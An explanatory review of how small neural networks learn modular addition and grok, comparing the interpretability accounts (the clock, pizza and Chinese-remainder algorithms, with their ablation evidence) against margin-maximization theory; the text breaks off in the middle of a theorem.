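# Modular addition and grokking: where learning theory and mechanistic interpretability agreed, and why the agreement has not spread

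## Modular addition, grokking and two ways of explaining a network

Modular addition takes two whole numbers and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number p, usually a prime. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the everyday example of a clock, where five hours after 9am is 2pm because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

Nobody needs a neural network to do modular addition, but researchers train small networks on it, partly because a person can look at every weight and partly because these networks sometimes fit their training examples early and start to answer unseen examples correctly only much later. This delay is known as grokking. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call modular addition the fruit fly of grokking.

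Two groups of researchers have tried to explain what the trained networks do, one by examining their internal workings and the other by proving theorems about what training favors. For modular addition, both arrived at explanations based on sine and cosine waves. Such agreement is rare, so it matters how far it goes and why it has been so hard to reach on other tasks.

### The task and the network

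For p = 7 the whole task fits in a small table.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each cell is one example, so there are p² examples in total, which is 49 here and 12,769 for p = 113, the modulus that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network trains on some of the cells and is tested on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare this in *Grokking* to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

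Each input number is one-hot encoded as a list of p entries, all zero except for a 1 that marks the number's place. For p = 7, the number 3 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Any two of these lists are equally far apart, so the input doesn't indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4, or even that the symbols are numbers.

Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. For p = 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which covers every nonzero number once. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and 3⁵ leaves remainder 5, as does 12. The two tasks are equivalent for a network with one-hot inputs. This input encoding contains no circle or number line, so any that appears inside the network must come from the pattern of answers and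 from the training.

The simplest network in this literature has two layers. In the version that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, it computes

$$f(a,b)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m\,\sigma(\theta_m[a]+\theta_m[b]).$$

The network has M hidden neurons, and neuron m has two lists of p weights, an input list θ and an output list ξ. The one-hot inputs select entries a and b of the input list. The neuron adds those two entries, applies a nonlinear function σ (either ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or squaring), and multiplies its whole output list by the result. Summing the resulting lists over all neurons gives p logits, one for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the largest logit. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, each neuron adds its entries for 3 and 5, and the network is right if the logit for 1 is the largest.

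During training, a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct answer.

The networks vary from paper to paper. Edelman and colleagues give each neuron separate input lists for a and b. Nanda and colleagues and Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Nearly all of these networks are large for the task. The main one in He and colleagues has 512 neurons for p = 23, and its 23,552 weights could store the whole table of 529 cells.

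### Grokking

Power and colleagues, a group then mostly at OpenAI, named grokking and gave the first full description of it; a workshop version, Power, Burda and colleagues (2021), had appeared the year before. They discovered it by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run that had failed by the usual standards, because the network had memorized its training examples but was doing badly on the others. Automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on the unseen examples too. The word "grok" comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used it to mean understanding something so completely that one becomes part of it.

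The best-known curve in the paper is for division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. This run used no weight decay, the penalty that steadily shrinks weights during training, although several explanations of the delay rely on it. In the paper's other experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other interventions.

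The delay also depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near 25–30% of the data, removing another 1% of the examples lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together. On some tables the network never generalized within the training budget. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even with 95% of the cells filled in.

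Pearce and colleagues stress that grokking disappears if model size, weight decay or data size is slightly off. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks where it normally occurs. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no neurons. Grokking and modular addition are therefore separate subjects that are often studied with the same experiment, and an explanation of one need not explain the other.

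### Reading a list of weights as waves

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of some networks trained on modular addition and saw the numbers arranged around a loop. A loop suggests something periodic, and the standard tool for finding periodic structure in a list is the discrete Fourier transform. It rewrites a list of p numbers as an average plus a sum of waves:

$$x[n]=c+\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{p}+\phi_k\right).$$

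The frequency k is the number of complete cycles the wave makes as n runs once through the list. The magnitude α is the wave's height. The phase φ is an angle that sets the wave's position in its cycle at n = 0, so changing the phase shifts the wave sideways without changing its shape.

Suppose one neuron has the seven input weights in the top row below. They look like noise.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
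|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list | 1.33 | 4.62 | 0.11 | −2.60 | 1.97 | 2.65 | −1.08 |
| Average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.67 | 3.00 | −0.67 | −2.70 | 1.87 | 1.87 | −2.70 |
| Frequency 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four lower rows add up to the top one. Most of the list is a wave of frequency 2 and magnitude 3. It peaks at n = 1 and n = 4.5. Its phase is about −103 degrees, so at n = 0 it is about 103 degrees short of its peak.

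We find this wave by multiplying the list entry by entry with cos(2π·2n/7), adding up the products and scaling the sum by 2/7, which gives −0.67. Doing the same with the sine gives 2.92. The wave's magnitude is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two numbers, which is 3, and their ratio, together with their signs, fixes the phase.

Any list of numbers can be decomposed into Fourier components, even a random one. A list of seven numbers, for example, becomes one average, three magnitudes and three phases. We therefore learn nothing about a neuron from the fact that its weights decompose into waves. A sparse spectrum would be informative, with nearly all the magnitude at one frequency or a few, because a random list would spread it over all of them. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, so a concentrated spectrum would be hard to attribute to chance.

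### Two kinds of explanation

Edelman and colleagues ask which algorithm the trained network implements, "and why?" The two halves of that question belong to different research communities.

Mechanistic interpretability addresses the first half. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's main method as reverse engineering in three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypotheses, returning to an earlier step if the tests fail. A common test is ablation, in which researchers delete or replace the part that supposedly matters and check whether performance collapses, then do the same to the parts that supposedly don't. They usually study one network after its training has finished. An explanation succeeds if someone who knows the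 mechanism can predict or deliberately change what the network does.

Learning theory grew out of a different question: why do networks work on new data at all? Vardi (2022) sets out the puzzle in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. A degree-8 polynomial fitted to noisy points from a cubic passes closer to the points than a cubic does, but makes worse predictions between them. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so they should have the same problem, only much worse. Many settings of the weights fit the data and most of them generalize badly, yet gradient descent tends to end at one that generalizes well. This tendency is called implicit bias, and it depends on the training method as well as the data. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, a popular optimizer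 with adaptive step sizes, changes the bias.

A typical explanation of this kind has two steps. The first is a proof that training drives the weights toward an extreme solution, such as the one with the smallest norm or the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. The second is a bound, often a much older result, showing that such solutions make few errors on new data. Both steps work for linear classifiers. For nonlinear networks, Vardi is unsure whether the known bounds are tight enough to describe practice. Much of the work uses models simple enough for proofs. For example, *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies networks that have no nonlinear step.

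Interpretability research and learning theory produce different kinds of results, which is why work in the two fields rarely connects. An interpretability researcher describes a mechanism, while a theorist proves an inequality about test error that holds for every network with the required norm or margin, whatever algorithm the network runs. Two networks could add numbers in entirely different ways and receive the same bound, so the description and the bound are compatible, but neither can confirm the other.

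The data are a further obstacle. Theorists have usually assumed very simple data, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, while interpretability researchers pick a task because its structure is interesting. These theorists argue for their own program, a "learning mechanics" that would describe training through aggregate quantities, and they compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They call interpretability a largely qualitative science so far, and they think a quantitative theory of training will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. Their open problems include a formal definition of the word "feature", which seems the most serious. Without a mathematical definition, nobody can prove that a network learns a given feature.

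Modular addition avoids most of these difficulties. The full dataset is a known, finite table. A candidate feature can be defined exactly, as a wave of frequency k in a list of p weights, so theorists can prove theorems about the same object that interpretability researchers measure. It also helps that both groups were interested in the problem. In a later review of his own write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says that he had picked, half by accident, a problem that people already cared about for other reasons and where interpretation was unusually easy. But modular addition is a very special case. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what today's networks do.

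### Four questions

"The theory agrees with the experiments" could mean several things here, and it is worth pulling them apart.

1. Which features does the network learn? There is a match if a derivation that starts from the table, the architecture and the training rule arrives at the weight patterns that people find in trained networks.
2. How does the network combine them into an answer? There is a match if the derived formula for the logits is the one the network computes, as shown by its weights and by ablation and not merely by its accuracy.
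3. Which of the possible features does a given run select? There is a match if someone can name the run's frequencies in advance from its random starting weights.
4. When does generalization arrive? There is a match if the theory gives the training step at which test accuracy rises, and goes on giving it correctly when the size of the training set or the weight decay changes.

On the first question, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that training need not discover waves just because waves can represent modular addition. It adds that an analysis that writes the weights as waves from the start has already assumed a link between waves and the task.

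He and colleagues organize their study around three similar questions: how the network uses its features, how those features emerge from random initialization, and how the two together account for grokking. The second question covers both why the features are waves and why a particular run settled on the frequencies it did. These can have separate answers, since a proof about the best possible weights might explain why the features are waves without explaining the choice of frequencies.

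Such a proof would also not show when anything happens during training, since the best possible weights are the same however long training takes to approach them. Some of the set-ups rule out the fourth question because they train on all p² cells, leaving no unseen examples on which the network could generalize late. Edelman and colleagues do this for simplicity, and He and colleagues do it in most of their experiments because it makes training more stable and the model easier to interpret.

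## What was found by taking trained networks apart

Nanda and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how a trained network does modular addition. They named the procedure Fourier multiplication, though most later papers call it the clock algorithm. A small example is enough to show that the procedure works, but not that a trained network uses it.

### The algorithm on 5 + 4 modulo 7

The right answer is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. For a frequency k, let w be the angle 2πk/7. With k = 1, w is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51 degrees.

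The network first turns each input number into a point on a circle using its embedding, a learned table that gives every number its own list of weights. The point for a is (cos(wa), sin(wa)), and the point for b is (cos(wb), sin(wb)). At frequency 1, the number 5 lands at (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 at (−0.90, −0.43).

Next it combines the two points with the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
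$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Here they give −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of the number 2. Nine sevenths of a turn ends at the same place as two sevenths, so taking the remainder requires no separate step.

The network then scores each candidate answer c by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 2. The factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) depend only on c, so they can be fixed numbers in the output weights. The network does the same at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

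| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| All three | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

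With frequency 1 alone, the answer 2 leads the runners-up by 0.38. The lead is 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with all three. It grows because 2 scores well at every frequency, while the runners-up change: they are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3.

For p = 113, a single frequency would give the correct answer a lead of only about 0.0015, because neighboring points on the circle are close together. A network could magnify that lead with very large weights, but weight decay penalizes them, and adding a few more frequencies incurs a much smaller penalty.

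### Evidence from one transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, about 3,800 examples, with a weight decay of 1. They made 40,000 passes through the training set, and the network generalized after roughly 10,000.

The input is a, then b, then an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Four attention heads bring information about a and b to that position, in proportions that can depend on the inputs. The result goes through a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, whose outputs determine the 113 logits.

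A Fourier transform of the embedding showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size. Five of them mattered in the rest of the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies. The attention patterns, neurons and logits were also periodic.

Periodicity shows that waves are present, but not that the network adds angles. Better evidence comes from the weights that connect the neurons to the logits. If the algorithm is right, these weights should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. A matrix built from those ten directions differed from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size. The authors then measured what the neurons supply along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 14 they found mainly

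$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires this combination, with equal coefficients. In each of the ten directions, a single term in cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits over the whole table.

Individual neurons were also fairly simple. For 433 of the 512, a polynomial of degree at most two in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through sines and cosines of that frequency.

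The authors then changed the network to see what would break.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

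Guessing every answer with equal probability would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than uniform guessing without its ten directions. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out lowered the loss, so those parts seem to have been slightly harmful.

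This is unusually strong evidence by the standards of interpretability. The formula passes the ablation test in both directions and has very little freedom to fit by accident. Most of the numbers come from one network, although Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other depths, moduli and shares of the data. The evidence is weakest for the middle of the computation. The logits show that the network computes cos(w(a+b)), but it could do so in more than one way.

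### Clock and pizza

The identities above multiply a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the embedding of one number by a weight that may depend on the other. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that approximately computed such products. A plain ReLU layer doesn't multiply its inputs together, so it would have to approximate the product.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers for p = 59, a standard one and one with its attention fixed at a constant. With constant attention, the network essentially adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to its ReLU neurons. It still solved the task, and its embeddings still formed circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used a different algorithm, which they named the pizza.

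The pizza works with the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The direction of the midpoint gives the sum, but at half the angle, and the factor in front can be negative and flip it to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the center, and the region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. Absolute values remove the ambiguous sign and double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons are enough to make an absolute value. The resulting score is

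$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The clock's score lacks the first factor, so the two algorithms are easy to tell apart in theory. The clock gives the correct answer the same score for every pair with the same sum, whereas the pizza gives it a lower score when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is near the center. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2 modulo 7, and their scores for that answer are as follows.

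| Score for the answer 2 | 5 + 4 | 6 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, any frequency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza, frequency 1 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Pizza, frequency 2 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pizza, frequency 3 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

A pair that is weak at one frequency can be strong at another, so a pizza network has a second reason to use several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the standard transformer.

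Fitted to the logits of the constant-attention network one circle at a time, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula about 99%. The clock result shows that an incorrect account of the algorithm can still fit most of the data.

To classify many networks at once, *The Clock and the Pizza* defines a measure called distance irrelevance. It is the spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b largely determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. A second measure compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. The responses were almost identical in the constant-attention network, but this is nearly guaranteed in a network that uses little more than the sum of the embeddings.

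Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention set at levels from constant to fully learned. As attention increased, the networks switched from pizza to clock over a fairly narrow range, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves.

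That number counts against the claim that networks always learn circles, but the criterion was strict. Each of the four main directions of variation in the embedding had to be an almost pure wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail even if its embedding consisted entirely of waves. It remains unclear how many of the rejected networks mixed frequencies in this way, and the paper left the analysis of rejected networks for later.

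### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the differences between these algorithms are superficial, and that clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This matters beyond modular addition because, if small changes to a network lead to different algorithms on such a simple task, there is little hope of describing large networks in general terms.

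Under the exact Chinese remainder theorem, a large modulus can be split into smaller ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. Each of these evenly spaced sets is a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup.

A prime modulus can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, the best-scoring candidates are {1, 2, 3} at frequency 1, {2, 5, 6} at frequency 2 and {0, 2, 4} at frequency 3, and the only number in all three sets is 2. In the network, numbers belong to these sets by degree, and the network adds scores instead of intersecting sets.

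Their theory also shows that if a network adds m equally weighted cosines with frequencies drawn at random, m only has to grow with the logarithm of p to keep the correct answer well ahead of the others. For p = 113, their bound guarantees that five random frequencies give a lead above 0.87 at least half the time, compared with a lead of 0.0015 for one frequency. In experiments on prime and composite moduli, the number of frequencies in clocks, pizzas and multilayer networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

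McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly all neurons received the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with such waves left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings. For modulus 66, which does have exact cosets, every type of network favored the frequencies that match those cosets.

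The evidence for this common template is good, but the template is very general. The paper compares it to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. It also acknowledges that clock and pizza circuits may compute the features in very different ways. The result therefore does not refute Zhong and colleagues, who were asking about the implementation.

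A follow-up from the same group does contradict them. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that the clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the ReLU neurons, one frequency at a time. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc characteristic of the pizza, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance, and the neurons responded most strongly when a was close to b.

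They then compared 703 trained networks and found that learned and constant attention gave almost the same distribution of neuron phases. The exception was a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its neurons' inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. The disc is a flattened projection of this torus, so they count all the networks as one family.

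I think the disc convincingly describes what enters the neurons, but it does not fit easily with the logits. If a network had pure pizza logits, the clock formula would explain at most 8/π², or 81%, of their variance, because it misses the factor that depends on a − b. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, it explained 95%. A ReLU's output scales with its input, so a pair near the center of the disc should produce small logits unless biases or another part of the network compensate. Something between the disc and the logits must therefore even out the differences in logit size between pairs in at least some transformers with learned attention.

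Later papers have not settled the matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, mentions the two algorithms and the unification side by side, and so does *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), which re-examines the five-frequency circuit of Nanda and colleagues.

### How the neurons combine

Both algorithms describe what a whole network does, and no single neuron computes either of them. He et al. work out how the neurons' outputs add up to an answer in the two-layer ReLU network introduced earlier, with p = 23.

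After training, each neuron's input list was close to a cosine wave with one frequency and a phase φ. Its output list was a wave of the same frequency with phase 2φ. In this pattern, called phase alignment, the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, which are equal here because a and b share one list of weights. The waves had similar heights across neurons. Together the neurons used all 11 frequencies, and within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle.

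The even spread turns out to be essential. He and colleagues do the mathematics for neurons that square their input, which is easier than ReLU. Such a neuron adds to the logit for c an amount proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big\{\cos(w(a+b-c))+2\cos(wc+2\varphi)+\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big\}.$$

Only the first term in the braces peaks at the right answer. The second is twice as large and does not depend on a + b, so a single neuron's output is unreliable. Unlike the first term, the other two contain φ. When the phases are evenly spread, these two terms are positive for some neurons and negative for others, and they sum to zero. He et al. call this majority voting.

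What remains still includes the factor that depends on a − b, now squared because the neurons square their input. Multiplying it out gives

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

Cosines of all frequencies, added together, cancel everywhere except where their argument is zero, as in the last row of the table for p = 7. The sum over frequencies therefore has one peak at c = a + b and two smaller ones at 2a and 2b. With N neurons per frequency and a scale s set by the size of the weights, the logit for c is

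$$\frac{sN}{2}\left\{-1+\frac p2\,\mathbb 1[c=a+b]+\frac p4\,\mathbb 1[c=2a]+\frac p4\,\mathbb 1[c=2b]\right\},$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the equation in brackets holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. The authors call this a flawed indicator function, because a perfect one would be nonzero only at the right answer.

For p = 23 and the sum 5 + 4, the expression in braces is 10.5 for the right answer, 9. It is 4.75 for the false peaks at 10 and 8, and −1 for the other twenty candidates. If a = b, the three peaks coincide and the value there is 22. The right answer always has the highest value, and once the weights are large enough, softmax gives it nearly all the probability.

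This derivation assumes exact cancellation, equal heights and the same number of neurons for every frequency, none of which holds exactly in a trained network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a related result for ReLU neurons with separate input phases for a and b. If the input phases are random and each output phase is their sum, the probability that the network is correct approaches 1 as it gets wider.

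Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built such networks by hand at several widths for p = 97, with cosine weights and random phases. With ReLU, accuracy was 37% with 64 neurons, 75% with 128, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512. With squaring, it was already 96% with 64 neurons. Cancellation by random phases uses neurons inefficiently, which may be one reason why these results are clearest in networks much larger than the task seems to need.

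### Swapping the activation function

If the squaring calculation describes the ReLU network, a network trained with ReLU should still work after ReLU is replaced. He and colleagues tried several replacements at test time, without retraining.

| Function at test time | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| Absolute value | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
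| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| eˣ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| x | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

With x or x³ the network does no better than guessing, which would be right 4.3% of the time, while x⁸ leaves its accuracy unchanged. The same cancellation explains both results. A term contributes to the sum over neurons only if φ drops out of it. Even powers of the input produce waves with phases such as 2φ, which the output phase of 2φ can cancel. Odd powers produce only odd multiples of φ, which it cannot cancel, so no term contributes. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|. The x part vanishes in the sum, so the network's output comes from the |x| part, which is even.

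This tests the explanation better than another good fit would have. An explanation that only described the weights would give no reason to expect perfect accuracy with x⁸ and accuracy no better than guessing with x³. The result also justifies analyzing squaring in place of ReLU, at least for the trained network.

### Cosines or square waves

The cosine shape of the weights is less certain than the other findings. Swaroop trained ReLU networks on 30% of the addition table for p = 97, with separate input lists for a and b. Across 15 random seeds, the input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. Phase alignment was still nearly perfect.

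A Fourier transform can hide this difference. About four fifths of a square wave's power is at its main frequency, so a researcher who looks only for the strongest frequency will find one that clearly dominates in either case. In Swaroop's hand-built networks, square input waves gave slightly higher accuracy than cosines at every width tested when the activation was ReLU, whereas cosines did better when it was squaring. That suggests the best shape depends on the activation function. It doesn't explain why He and colleagues saw cosines in their ReLU networks, although the two set-ups also differ in the modulus, the fraction of the table used for training and whether a and b share weights.

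Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the training labels wrong, and they reached only 0.40% accuracy on the held-out pairs. Swaroop then identified each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced its weights with ideal waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs, which raised accuracy to 95.8%. The networks had learned most of the algorithm even though they got nearly every new example wrong, so test accuracy can be a very poor guide to what a network has learned.

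### Why training arrives there

All of this evidence describes the weights that training produced but doesn't explain why training produced them. Ablation can establish that a network depends on frequency 14, but not why it uses 14 instead of 15, since the algorithm works equally well with either. To trace the choice to a competition between frequencies during training, He and colleagues had to analyze gradient descent.

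Even the measurements that Nanda and colleagues made during training depended on the finished network, whose key frequencies they used to track its earlier progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes this as the usual procedure for such measures. The procedure can show when a known circuit forms, but not why that circuit forms instead of another.

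Earlier work had found that a network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs uses every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues showed that adding either a learned embedding or another hidden layer makes the network use far fewer. They can produce this change at will, but they too say they don't know why it happens.

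## What margin maximization proves about the learned weights

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive the wave-shaped weights from the addition table, a two-layer network and a penalty on large weights, without looking inside any trained network. In their solution, each neuron has a single frequency and aligned phases, the pattern that He and colleagues later measured. They also prove that the network with the largest margin must use every frequency, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of 56.

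### The normalized margin

The margin on a single example is the correct logit minus the largest wrong logit. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin among its examples, so a network with a positive dataset margin answers every example correctly.

In the network that Morwani and colleagues study, the logit for the answer c is

$$f_c(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(u_i[a]+v_i[b]\big)^2\,w_i[c].$$

Each neuron has input lists u and v, one for each of the two numbers, and an output list w. It adds the entries that the two numbers select and squares the sum. Doubling every weight quadruples the square and multiplies all logits by eight, so every lead grows eightfold even though the network gives the same answers. The normalized margin removes this effect of scale because it is the margin after multiplying all weights by a common factor that makes their norm, a measure of their total size, equal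 to 1.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) links margin maximization to training. They consider the usual training objective, which is the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer) plus a penalty of λ times a power of the norm of the weights. They prove that as λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimum approaches the largest value that any network of that architecture can reach. The result holds for any norm and for any network in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

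A rough version of the argument fits in one line. If the weights of the squaring network have norm R and normalized margin γ, the smallest lead is R³γ, and the objective is roughly

$$e^{-R^3\gamma}+\lambda R^{r}.$$

A network with a larger γ can bring the first term down to a given level with a smaller R, so its penalty is smaller. When λ is tiny, the best R is very large and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest lead, so in the limit the worst example matters rather than the average.

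The theorem describes the global minimum but does not guarantee that gradient descent finds it. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches it for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but they assume that the output grows with the square of the weights. The squaring network's output grows with the cube, so their proof does not cover it, and whether training reaches the optimum has to be tested by experiment.

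Theorists normally use the margin to bound the error on new data. Morwani and colleagues instead ask what the weights with the largest margin look like.

### The theorem

Their norm is an unusual one, called L₂,₃. It takes the Euclidean length of each neuron's 3p weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root:

$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\omega_i\|^3\Big)^{1/3},\qquad \omega_i=(u_i,v_i,w_i).$$

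Their Theorem 7 concerns an odd prime p, all p² cells of the table and a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The largest normalized margin is then

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

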